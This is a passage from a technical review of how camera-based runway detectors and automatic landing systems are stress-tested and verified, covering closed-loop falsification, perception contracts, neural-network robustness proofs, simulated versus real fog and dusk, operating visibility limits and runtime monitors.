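A closed-loop test can help show whether an error would endanger the aircraft, which testers cannot judge from a single image. The vision system's estimate steers a simulated aircraft, and the aircraft's movement determines the next image. Some errors shrink as the simulated flight continues, while others grow.

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) provide an early example in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, which first appeared at a 2021 conference. They simulated landings of a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft, at Ann Arbor, Michigan. They required the aircraft to stay within limits on its speed in three directions and its distance from the centreline and the glide path. They then used Breach, a falsification tool, to search for violations during the last 800 m.

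The first tests gave the controller the true position with added noise, which was increased until Breach found a violation of the requirement. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m sideways, 2.5° in yaw and 15% in distance. The vision system's average errors were much smaller, at 0.28 m sideways and 4.4 m in distance, and landings that used it from the glide path met the requirement.

The noise test was not very demanding. Breach tried only five noise samples at each level. If one noise sequence in ten caused a violation, five random samples would find no violation 59% of the time. Breach also added noise to only one quantity at a time, so it could not find combinations of errors, such as sideways and yaw errors, that were tolerable separately but caused a violation together.

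A second test varied two conditions together by starting the aircraft up to 10 m to the side of the glide path and up to 10 m above or below it. With perfect position data, the aircraft could start 6 m to one side or 7 m to the other and still meet the requirement. With the vision system, these figures fell to 4 and 6 m. In some failed landings, the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the camera's view, a failure that a test of separate images would miss. All of these tests were in still air, and none varied the weather or light.

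### Perception contracts

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) searched for combinations of ambient light and sun angle in which a simulated aircraft could land safely. A perception contract specifies how much error the vision system's estimate may have at each aircraft position. Testers can check the contract on labelled images without flying a landing, and engineers can use it to calculate whether the whole landing is safe.

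To build the contract, the researchers generated about 40,000 images and recorded the pipeline's estimates. For each true position, software fitted a region large enough to contain at least 91% of the estimates. It then calculated every path the aircraft could take if the estimate fell anywhere within that region. If some paths left the safe corridor, the software removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divided the starting positions into smaller groups and repeated the process.

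After 12 rounds, all the remaining paths stayed inside the corridor. The safe lighting conditions formed an irregular shape. Glare hid the runway's features when ambient light was near normal and the sun was at 14° to 23° to the runway. At about half the normal ambient light, sun from the same angles made up for the darkness and the system worked reliably. So stressors can cancel out as well as add up, and testing light and sun angle separately would have missed both effects.

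The safety proof holds only if the estimate always stays within the contract, and in the samples it did so 92.4% of the time. In 30 simulated landings under the supposedly safe conditions, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. All 30 landings still met the requirement, which is encouraging statistical evidence but not a proof about the real vision system. Under the lighting conditions that the software had removed, eight of ten landings failed.

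The method can also find failures. When Li and colleagues allowed a wider range of starting heights, the software returned a set of starting positions and lighting conditions from which all 30 simulated landings failed. In a separate test, a simulated racing drone flew through gates in fog and dim light. The safe combinations of fog and light formed a rounded region around clear, bright conditions. The drone completed all 20 flights in conditions inside this region but failed 19 of 20 outside it.

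*A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Jia, 2023) describes how to build a landing simulation for this kind of study. Li and colleagues planned to try their method on real hardware. They warn that a contract may not hold if conditions in service differ from those in the samples.

### What a proof covers that a search does not

DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that the usual formal analysis does not apply directly to neural networks, so developers often fall back on held-out test data. Formal verification of neural networks is meant to fill this gap by proving that every image in a stated set gives an acceptable output.

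Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, did this for a network that marks 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. PnP then uses the keypoints to calculate the aircraft's pose relative to the camera. The network produces a heat map for each keypoint and places the point at that map's brightest pixel. To cover a range of brightness, Luo and Liu consider every blend of three versions of an image (darker, original and brighter).

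The verification software calculates a set of heat maps that includes every one the network could produce from those blends. A solver then looks for a heat map in the set that would move the keypoints too far. If the solver finds none, the network is proven robust for all the blends. If it finds one, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heat maps the network could never produce.

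The table compares these proofs with ordinary tests on 100 random images from each set. The tolerance is the permitted error in rotation and position on each of three axes. The occlusion columns cover images in which people, vehicles or other objects partly hide the aircraft.

| Permitted pose error | Brightness ±2 levels: passed 100 tests | Proven | Four occluding objects: passed 100 tests | Proven |
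|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 51.6% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 63.7% | 89.0% | 20.9% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.6% | 7.2% | 67.9% | 1.9% |

With the strictest tolerance and a brightness change of two levels, 79 of 97 images passed all 100 random tests but could not be proven robust. The network may be robust on most of them, or the tests may have missed rare failures. A search can confirm that a failure exists, but unlike a proof, it cannot establish robustness when it finds none.

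Checking the keypoints jointly improved on the earlier method in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), which checked each keypoint separately and so ruled out many harmless combinations of small errors. On the same brightness changes, the earlier method proved about 55% of the images robust at the loosest tolerance and none at the stricter ones.

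The stressors in these proofs are still tiny. A brightness change of two levels out of 255 is barely visible, whereas the lighter haze in the worked example removes 20 levels of contrast between runway and grass. The network's input images are also small, at 64 by 64 pixels. In a LARD 2.0 image shrunk to that size, a runway 6,000 m away would be less than half a pixel wide. Even so, each proof for a two-level brightness change took more than a minute on average.

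Proofs that cover fog, glare or blur seem to be lacking for networks that mark runway corners. Bougacha and colleagues say that Kouvaros and colleagues' *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023) provides guarantees for the vision stage of a landing system, but Luo and Liu note that it, too, treats keypoints independently. NNLander-Verif replaces camera images with a geometric model of what the camera should see. Li and colleagues say that this gives strong guarantees but does not account for changes in the environment. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) continues the work on geometric models.

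Theau and Ducoffe propose using a fast search to find the most dangerous ranges of roll and contrast, then a slower proof to examine them. For roll, the proof would need a different way to describe the set of images, because blending an upright runway with a rotated one produces a double exposure rather than a runway at an intermediate angle. Fog poses a similar problem. Blending a clear image with a foggy one gives the right intermediate fog only if everything in the picture is at the same distance from the camera.

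## Whether simulated conditions predict real failures

A simulated stress test is valid if the detector fails at about the same severity in simulation as in flight. The images don't have to look convincing to a person, so a crude grey haze is good enough if it hides the runway at the right distance. The test is misleading if the detector finds runways in the simulated haze that it would miss in real haze, however realistic the rendering looks.

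### Where stressed images come from

| Source | What the tester controls | What is unrealistic | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | Severity, with everything else unchanged | Whatever the filter leaves out, such as sensor noise or bright lamps | Free, as the original label still applies |
| Flight simulators | Aircraft position, weather, time of day, camera | Textures, terrain and the simulator's own model of weather | Automatic, once the runway coordinates match the scenery |
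| Generative models | A written prompt or example picture, rarely a physical severity | The model may move, erase or invent runway markings | Someone must check that the old label still fits |
| Fog chambers | Visibility, with real droplets and a real camera | Short distances, scale models, artificial daylight | Cheap, as the scene stays still |
| Shaker tables | Frequency and amplitude | The movement may differ from that of the aircraft's own mount | Cheap, as the scene stays still |
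| Real flights and drives | Route and time, but not the weather | Little, though the worst conditions are rare | Expensive |

A short fog chamber can reproduce the contrast of a much longer view, because contrast depends only on the ratio of distance to optical range. For example, a tester with a 30 m chamber may want to reproduce the view of a 3 km runway from 2,500 m before its near end. The far end is then 5,500 m away, so a 1:183 scale model just fits. The model runway is 25 cm wide, and fog with an optical range of 27 m represents haze with a range of 5,000 m. But the scale also magnifies any unevenness in the fog, so a thin patch 1 m wide acts like one 183 m wide.

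Labelling real images takes much longer than collecting them. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and tested in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The team recorded over 40 approaches and about 20,000 images on three two-hour flights in Florida. A trained worker takes about 20 seconds to mark the runway in one image, so six hours of flying led to about 111 hours of labelling. The whole project used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, which would take over 1,100 hours to label at that rate.

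Software can calculate the labels for simulator images from the positions of the camera and the runway. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours to render the LARD 2.0 images from each source, but only minutes to label them. They first had to correct the runway coordinates for each source, because the same coordinates can point to places several metres apart in different simulators. To do this, they rendered each runway end from directly above, located its corners with a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures, and converted those corners back into coordinates.

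### Eleven detectors and five simulators

Bougacha and colleagues also measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained eleven YOLOv11 detectors with the same architecture and settings but different images. They trained five on a single source each (ArcGIS, Bing Maps, Google Earth Studio, X-Plane or Flight Simulator), another five on every source but one, and the last on all five sources. They then tested every detector on every source, at airports absent from the training set.

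The detector trained on all five sources had the best average mAP, and leaving out any one source lowered the average. Among the detectors trained on a single source, the X-Plane one was clearly the worst overall. It did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Bougacha and colleagues suggest it had adapted too closely to X-Plane's 3D runway models and their textures.

The detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both show flat scenery, did reasonably well on each other's images. They did worse on images from Flight Simulator and Google Earth Studio, which show buildings in three dimensions. Google Earth Studio combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional objects, and it was the best single source to train on. But on Flight Simulator images, the detector trained on everything except Google Earth Studio beat the one trained on all five sources.

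The detector trained on all five sources may have done better partly because it had several times as many training images as the single-source detectors. Each source supplied between 18,000 and 26,000 images. Quantity is less likely to explain why the detector trained on X-Plane did poorly, because the other single-source detectors also had small training sets.

A tester who sees a detector fail in simulated fog should also test it on clear images from the same simulator. If it does poorly on those too, the fog may not be the cause. Repeating the test in a second simulator also helps, provided the two work differently. Agreement between ArcGIS and Bing Maps would be weak evidence because they share many faults.

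The experiment included no real photographs and no bad weather. The detectors trained on four sources and tested on the fifth come closest to real flight, where the images come from a source the detector has never seen. But their good results apply only to another simulator in fine weather. X-Plane and Flight Simulator might both produce fog that is wrong in the same way. And X-Plane's weakness as a source of training images doesn't mean that its fog hides a runway at the wrong distance.

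### Artificial corruption and natural change

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied a broader version of this problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to see whether those that cope well with artificial effects also cope well with natural differences between photographs.

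They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose classifier A gets 80% of ordinary images right and 75% of changed ones, while classifier B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the changed images, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard classifiers to find β, the accuracy one would expect on changed images from a given accuracy on ordinary ones. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

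ρ = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

They calculated ρ for a range of artificial corruptions, including fog, snow and motion blur, and for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected to reproduce the original test set. Among the classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two was only 0.24, so robustness to the corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness to the new photographs.

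The result from Taori and colleagues is a good reason not to treat an average corruption score as a measure of robustness in general. It does not show that artificial fog is a poor guide to real fog, because the score averaged many effects and ImageNetV2 differs from the original ImageNet in how people collected the photographs, not specifically in weather. Taori and colleagues accept that a particular effect may predict a particular natural change, and they found that brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most.

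More recent evidence on weather and light is mixed. Training with artificial weather effects modestly raised the score of YOLO-RWY's baseline detector on real edge cases, but retraining on simulated darkness hardly helped Vinaykumar and Kamasani's search-and-rescue detector on real night images. Both results are about training, however. To find out whether simulated tests predict real failures, researchers would need to test the same detectors in simulated and real fog of the same visibility. No such tests of runway detectors seem to have been published.

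### Real fog, rain, snow and night on the road

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* measured how real weather affects road-object detectors. The researchers trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images, with no artificial effects, from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. They then tested them on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on 490 fog, 1,661 rain, 496 snow and 487 night images from a second dataset, ACDC. The table gives mAP at a minimum IoU of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

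| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Night cut the five detectors' scores by 50% to 63%, rain by 19% to 35% and snow by 16% to 24%. In fog, three of the detectors did slightly better than in clear air. The researchers counted any improvement, including a 7% gain for Faster R-CNN, as a drop of zero.

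Fog can hardly make vehicles easier to see, so something besides the weather must have affected the results. The dataset also changed, although the researchers describe their design as isolating the effect of weather. The clear images contain about 11 labelled cars each and the foggy ones about 4, so the foggy roads may simply have been easier scenes. The fog set also has only 23 buses, which count for a quarter of the average. All five detectors scored 9% to 13% lower on people in fog. A clear-weather test with ACDC's own cameras on the same roads would separate the effect of the weather from that of the dataset.

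The losses at night are more convincing. They are far larger than the losses on foggy images from the same dataset, and scores for cars fell by 22% to 34% on a night set that contains 2,000 of them. Scores for trucks fell by 73% to 91%, but the set has only 22 trucks.

Simulated fog appears much more harmful than this. Chaar and Weidl's detector, trained only on clear road images, lost 20% of its mAP in simulated fog with an optical range of 100 m. Their simulation may have been too harsh, or the real fog may have been thinner. The road study doesn't show which, because it sorts images by type of weather and doesn't report visibility.

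The detectors' ranking barely changed across conditions. YOLO11m had the highest score in every condition and DETR the lowest, while YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN swapped places in rain, snow and darkness. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80% on average, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. YOLO11m would still be the better choice in all five conditions because its score was higher in each, just as classifier B beats classifier A on changed images.

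The researchers also compared each detector's confidence with how often it was right. The average gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for the YOLO detectors, but for DETR it rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. This measure covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a detector can look well calibrated while missing most of the objects. A realistic simulation should reproduce changes in confidence as well as in mAP, because only boxes with confidence above the cut-off are kept.

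### How realistic is a simulated approach?

Zhu and colleagues devised a numerical test of realism for their runway simulator, PASS. They sorted 469 real approach images, from LARD and online landing videos, and 404 simulated ones into four airport categories (coastal, desert, mountain and urban). A general-purpose vision network turned each image into 384 numbers, and a second program used these to place the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. A simulated image passed if it was closer to real images of its own category than to those of at least two of the other three.

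In five runs of the mapping program, between 90% and 95% of the simulated images passed. An image placed at random would pass roughly half the time. Images of coastal airports seen from the middle of the approach did worse, with only 20 of 41 passing in four of the five runs. When Zhu and colleagues merged the coastal and urban categories and scored 307 of the 404 images, an average of 98% passed.

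This is evidence that a simulated desert airport looks more like a real desert airport than like a real city one. It provides little evidence about fog, because the comparison didn't group images by weather or use a runway detector. Real and simulated images of the same category could also form neighbouring but separate clusters on the map, so a detector might still respond to them differently.

In a further 72 runs, Zhu and colleagues fed simulated approaches to two existing navigation programs, which combined the images with simulated motion-sensor data. All but one run produced a complete track, so the data are usable, but this doesn't show that the programs would make the same errors in flight. They say the simulation does not replace validation on real flights. They couldn't match real and simulated images one to one because many of the real videos came without the aircraft's position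 or the camera's settings.

### A flight into dusk

The FAA flight tests are a rare record of a runway system failing in real conditions. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with Daedalean's system made 18 approaches over two flights. The first few approaches of the second flight had the sun in the picture and severe glare. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well on all its approaches to a runway that was not in its training data.

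As the light faded, the distance at which the system began to give guidance shrank gradually from 1.4 nautical miles (2.6 km), though it stayed above one nautical mile (1.9 km). On the final landing, in light well below the system's intended limits, the detector didn't find the runway. FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it.

The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 ms, so its images at dusk were darker than what the pilots saw. A simulation based on the pilots' impression would have made the images too bright and overestimated the detector's performance. The time of each approach gives the sun's elevation, so a simulator with the right exposure settings could reproduce the sequence, except for the effect of cloud on the light.

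Several other problems in the tests would not have shown up in edited photographs:

- During sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the intended one.
- Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like the two ends of a runway.
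- A slightly wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and height.

Eighteen approaches are too few to estimate how often such failures occur. The tests also used GPS as the reference, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, so they couldn't reveal smaller position errors.

The team planned its image collection by listing the conditions the data should cover, including the aircraft's position and attitude, the sun's elevation and azimuth, weather, season, runway lights and the surrounding terrain. Engineers checked the coverage regularly and planned more flights to fill the gaps. The team also created over 30,000 simulated images, partly for situations that are difficult or impossible to fly. It tested the network separately on simulated images, on real images similar to the training data, on whole approaches left out of training, and on runways left out entirely,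 with about 2,000 images in each set. Separate scores prevent good results on simulated images from hiding poor results on real ones. The team did not collect a final test set because the system was still being designed.

### Checking a simulation against real approaches

A team can check its simulation directly if it records the severity of the stressor during real approaches:

1. Fly approaches in a range of conditions. Take the optical range from airport sensors, the sun's direction from the time and place, and the blur from a gyroscope on the camera and the exposure times.
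2. Recreate each approach in the simulation with the same runway, aircraft positions, camera settings and measured severity.
3. Compare the images before running the detector. The runway's contrast with the grass, the noise and the width of the runway's edges should all match.
4. Run the same detector with the same confidence cut-off on both sets, and compare the response curves, first failures, false runways and position errors.
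5. If the results differ by more than a tolerance set in advance, correct the simulation and check it on new approaches. If it still disagrees, stop using it for that stressor.

The airport's sensor measures visibility near the ground, which may differ from the visibility along the camera's line of sight. The images provide a second estimate. If the runway's contrast is C₁ at distance d₁ and C₂ at a greater distance d₂, the fog equation gives

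β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

For example, if the runway is 22 brightness levels above the grass at 2,000 m and 12 levels above it at 3,000 m, β is 0.0006 per metre and the optical range is about 4,900 m. This calculation requires a fixed exposure and brightness values proportional to light. If the airport reports 1,500 m at the same time, the fog is probably layered, and the simulation needs a layer too.

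Testers can compare real and simulated approaches through steady haze by the distance at which the detector first finds the runway, because there is less haze between the aircraft and the runway as the aircraft gets closer. They use this distance because they can't thicken real fog over a single image until the detector fails. Suppose that over 20 approaches, the detector finds the simulated runway 400 m farther out than the real one on average, and these differences have a standard deviation of 500 m. The standard error is 500/√20, or 112 m, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 170 to 630 m, so the simulation is too easy. If the third step showed that the simulated images have too little noise, the team can add the missing noise and repeat the comparison.

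Response curves need more data. Suppose the simulation predicts a recall of 0.90 at some severity, and the team has 20 real approaches at that severity. If the prediction is right, the detector will find 15 or fewer of the 20 runways only 4% of the time, so a result that low would be good evidence against the simulation. But if the true recall is 0.80, the detector has only a 37% chance of doing that badly, so the team will usually fail to notice that its simulation overstates recall by ten percentage points.

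A successful check applies only to the severities it covered. Agreement in haze with visibility down to 3,000 m doesn't justify using the simulation at 800 m, where runway lights and their glow matter more. The team should also repeat the check after retraining the detector, because the new version may rely on features that the simulation gets wrong.

### Training and testing with the same weather filter

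A detector trained on artificial fog may learn the peculiarities of the filter as well as the appearance of fog. If the test uses the same filter, learning those peculiarities raises the score but doesn't help in flight.

A filter that adds haze to a clear photograph also reduces the sensor noise, which real haze does not. Suppose a runway in the photograph is 40 levels brighter than the grass, the noise is 2 levels, and the filter leaves 10% of the contrast. The difference falls to 4 levels and the noise to 0.2. Rounding to whole brightness levels raises the noise to about 0.35, so the difference is still 11 times the noise. In real haze, the difference is also 4 levels, but the camera's noise stays at about 2, so the difference is only twice the noise. A network trained with the filter can learn to amplify the faint contrast, which works very well on filtered images but also amplifies the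 noise in real ones.

To solve this problem, the tester needs a second filter or simulator that works differently, and real images of known visibility. Using different airports or fog densities for the test isn't enough, because the filter is still the same. Suppose a detector's recall in haze of a certain thickness is 0.40 before retraining, both with the two filters and in real haze. After retraining, recall is 0.85 with the training filter, 0.60 with the second filter and 0.55 in real haze. Only a third of the apparent gain of 0.45 would carry over to flight.

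Balduzzi and colleagues kept artificial alterations out of their validation sets and put fully simulated images in a separate set. A stress test can't avoid artificial images so completely, but it can reserve one weather filter that is never used in training.

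## Turning failure thresholds into operating limits

A failure threshold describes how a detector behaved on one set of images, in fog whose thickness the tester chose, but a crew deciding whether to start an approach has only a weather report. To give the crew a usable limit, the test team must add a margin for everything that could make a real approach harder than the test. The team must also decide what the aircraft should do when conditions are worse than the limit.

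### From a fog threshold to a minimum visibility

In the earlier worked example, a detector had to find the runway from 2,500 m on 99% of approaches. The fitted response curve gave a failure threshold at an optical range of 4,050 m, which rose to 4,600 m after allowing for the limited number of approaches in the test.

The next margin covers errors in the simulated fog. If the detector finds the simulated runway 400 m farther out than the real one, or 630 m at the upper end of the confidence interval, as in the earlier comparison, it may need to find a simulated runway from 3,130 m to find a real one from 2,500 m. The remaining contrast depends on distance divided by optical range, so the required optical range rises in proportion to distance, to 4,600 × 3,130 / 2,500 = 5,760 m. The true figure is a little higher because the runway also looks smaller from 3,130 m. Repeating the simulated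 test at that distance would measure the required range directly.

Reported visibility can also differ from visibility during the approach. For example, the airport's sensor might read 10% too high, visibility might fall by 15% between the report and the approach, and the airport might round visibility down to a multiple of 1,000 m.

| Step | Minimum optical range |
|---|---|
| Best estimate from the response curve | 4,050 m |
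| Allowing for the number of approaches tested | 4,600 m |
| Allowing for simulated fog that is too easy | 5,760 m |
| Allowing for a sensor that reads 10% high | 6,340 m |
| Allowing for a 15% fall before the approach | 7,450 m |
| Next reporting step | 8,000 m |

Adding every margin in full assumes that all the errors are at their worst on the same approach. If the errors are independent, the team can use a smaller combined margin. It applies the 400 m average in full, because that is a known bias, and combines the other factors by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. This gives 5,970 m, which would allow a limit of 6,000 m. But patchy fog can cause sensor errors and also thicken quickly, so the two weather errors may well occur together. Without data showing that they don't, 8,000 m is the safer choice.

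Even the 8,000 m figure corrects only for the simulation's average error. In that comparison, the gap also varied between approaches, with a standard deviation of 500 m. Some of that variation may come from inaccurate measurements of visibility. If the rest is real, recall falls more gradually in flight than in simulation, and 99% recall requires clearer air than the table suggests. The team would need data from more real approaches to find out.

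The limit must also include the other conditions under which it holds, such as no more than two pixels of blur and no sun in the frame. It applies only to finding the runway from 2,500 m. If the aircraft needed the camera only from 1,000 m, an optical range of 1,620 m would give the same contrast, before any margins. But on a 3° path, the aircraft would then be only 68 m above the elevation of the runway threshold, with little time left to deal with a failure.

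### What to do when conditions are worse than the limit

The simplest response is to bar crews from planning on a camera-based landing when the reported visibility is below 8,000 m. This works only for conditions that someone can measure before the approach. The airport can report visibility but not camera-mount vibration, so the aircraft also needs a response to problems that appear during the descent.

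A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the crew must be in full control by 1,000 m from the runway threshold and needs ten seconds to take over. At 70 m/s, the aircraft covers 700 m in that time. If the software takes two seconds to detect that it has lost the runway, the aircraft covers another 140 m, so the loss must occur at least 1,840 m out for the crew to take over in time. Inside that distance, the safer rule is to go around (abandon the approach and climb away) as soon as the software reports the loss.

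Switching to another sensor avoids the go-around if that sensor still works. An ILS can guide the aircraft through fog, but the camera may be in use because the airport has no ILS or because someone is jamming GPS. A second camera would probably fail in the same fog. The crew of a flight that depends on the camera must therefore choose an alternate airport with suitable landing aids before departure.

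### When retraining is the better response

A limit of 8,000 m might rule out too many flights to be worthwhile. Retraining can help if the failures come from the detector rather than the sensor, for example if a person can still mark the runway's corners in images where the detector fails.

The table also helps show which improvements would be worth the effort. If retraining lowered the threshold from 4,050 m to 3,000 m and the margins stayed in proportion, the minimum would fall from 7,450 m to about 5,520 m. Getting a fresh visibility reading during the approach would remove the 15% allowance and lower the minimum to 6,340 m without changing the detector. The second change lowers the minimum by less but is much easier to check.

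After retraining, the team has to repeat every test, including those for conditions the retraining did not target. In tests described earlier, retraining on bad weather or darkness made some detectors worse in snow, in smoke or in clear air. The team also has to choose the confidence cut-off again. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* rejects fine-tuning partly because it invalidates every calibration made for the previous network. The team also has to repeat the comparison with real flights.

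### What runtime monitors observe

A runtime monitor is a component that judges during operation whether the vision output can be trusted. It can trigger a warning or a go-around in conditions that no weather report covers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they are looking for:

- **Operating conditions.** An ODD monitor compares measurements such as the aircraft's position and attitude with the stated limits, usually by fixed rules.
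- **Unfamiliar images.** An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images, before the detector processes it.
- **Unusual behaviour of the network.** An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the detector's internal signals or its output for signs of an error. A low confidence score is one such sign, and a runway that jumps across the picture between frames is another.

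A monitor can miss a failure by accepting a wrong output, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. A stricter monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. On an aircraft, a false alarm may cause an unnecessary go-around, and frequent false alarms may lead the crew to ignore the warning.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared one monitor of each kind on the same runway detector, a small YOLOv5 network trained on 6,410 synthetic images from the first version of LARD. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway per image. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one, requiring an IoU of at least 0.7 for a match.

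The ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, because LARD has no weather data. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with an extreme value for any of these. The network monitor compared signals from the detector's last layer before the output with the ranges seen when the detector was right. The table restates the monitors' results as shares of the images the detector got wrong and of those it got right.

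| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Wrong share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

(The paper also gives the detector's recall as 0.781. With one runway per image, at least 21.9% of the images should then be wrong, so the two figures may come from slightly different settings.)

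Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the wrong images, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones, equal to 31% of all images. Of the images that got through, 17.7% were still wrong, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The image monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random, which would catch wrong and correct ones at the same rate. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, which is true in that they caught different errors. They also say that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

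The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because some test images lie outside the operational design domain and an aircraft should reject those even if the detector happens to be right. The monitor's bigger weakness is that it needs the aircraft's position from another source. Dario and colleagues suggest a GPS-like sensor, but that sensor may have failed by the time a crew relies on the camera.

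The test also used separate images rather than video, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for a whole approach. From 2,500 m, an aircraft at 70 m/s takes about 36 seconds to reach the runway threshold, and a camera records over 1,000 frames in that time. If the network monitor wrongly rejected 8% of them, the crew would get nearly 90 false alarms. Requiring a second of consecutive rejections before an alarm would remove isolated ones, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms will tend to come in runs. Testing the monitor on video would show how long those runs last.

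### Why monitors need stress tests of their own

Dario and colleagues also ran the image and network monitors on versions of the images that were artificially degraded at three severity levels, which have no physical unit. The table shows some of the results, again as shares of the wrong and correct images. Frosted blur imitates a view through frosted glass.

| Condition | Wrong images | Image monitor: wrong rejected | Image monitor: correct rejected | Network monitor: wrong rejected |
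|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20.2% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Fog, low | 24.2% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 76% | 79% | 22% |
| Fog, high | 29.3% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Random noise, high | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The image monitor recognises fog well but is poor at telling whether the detector has failed. In the thickest fog it rejected 94% of the images on which the detector was right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That may be so over a year of flights, but fog often lasts for a whole approach, and the camera would then be unavailable almost throughout. An operator may accept this if the operating limit already rules out flying in such fog, but it would be a poor result for a system intended to work in moderate haze.

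Frosted blur is more worrying. At the medium level, it nearly doubled the detector's error rate compared with undegraded images, but the image monitor still rejected about the same share of all images (19%). The blur scrambles fine detail but apparently leaves the four properties the monitor measures close to normal. Heavy noise had a similar effect on the network monitor, which let through 94% of the images the detector got wrong. Monitors rely on signals from the degraded image or from the network processing it, so the stressor that makes the detector fail can also make the monitor fail.

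The team should therefore apply each stressor to the detector and monitor together, at severities around the detector's failure threshold, and plot the detector's error rate and the monitor's rejection rate against severity. If the detector becomes unreliable below an optical range of 4,050 m but the monitor starts to reject images only below 3,000 m, unreliable outputs will pass the monitor between those values. The operating limit has to exclude that range, or the team has to make the monitor stricter and accept more false alarms.

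Retraining the detector also affects its monitors. The network monitor depends on the internal signals of one network, so the team must rebuild it. The image monitor's limits depend on the training images. If the team adds fog to those images and recalculates the limits, the monitor will accept more foggy images, whether or not the new detector works well on them.

### Confidence cut-offs for each kind of weather

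A system can also respond to bad weather by lowering the confidence cut-off, so the detector reports faint objects it would otherwise suppress. In November 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested a method that chooses a separate cut-off for each kind of weather and limits the average share of objects missed. The method does not change the detector, a YOLOv8 network trained on everyday photographs.

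The method is called conformal risk control. The tester collects n labelled images in one kind of weather and calculates R(τ), the average share of objects that the detector misses at a cut-off of τ. If α is the permitted share, the tester chooses the highest cut-off for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. With 128 foggy images and α at 20%, R(τ) can be at most 19.4%. A smaller α requires more images. An α of 1% requires at least 99, even if the detector misses nothing in them.

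Ninety-nine images are enough here, compared with the 299 needed earlier to demonstrate a recall of 0.99, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of calibration images the tester might draw. A tester who drew an easy set by chance could choose a cut-off that misses more than 1%, and the method does not provide 95% confidence in any particular cut-off.

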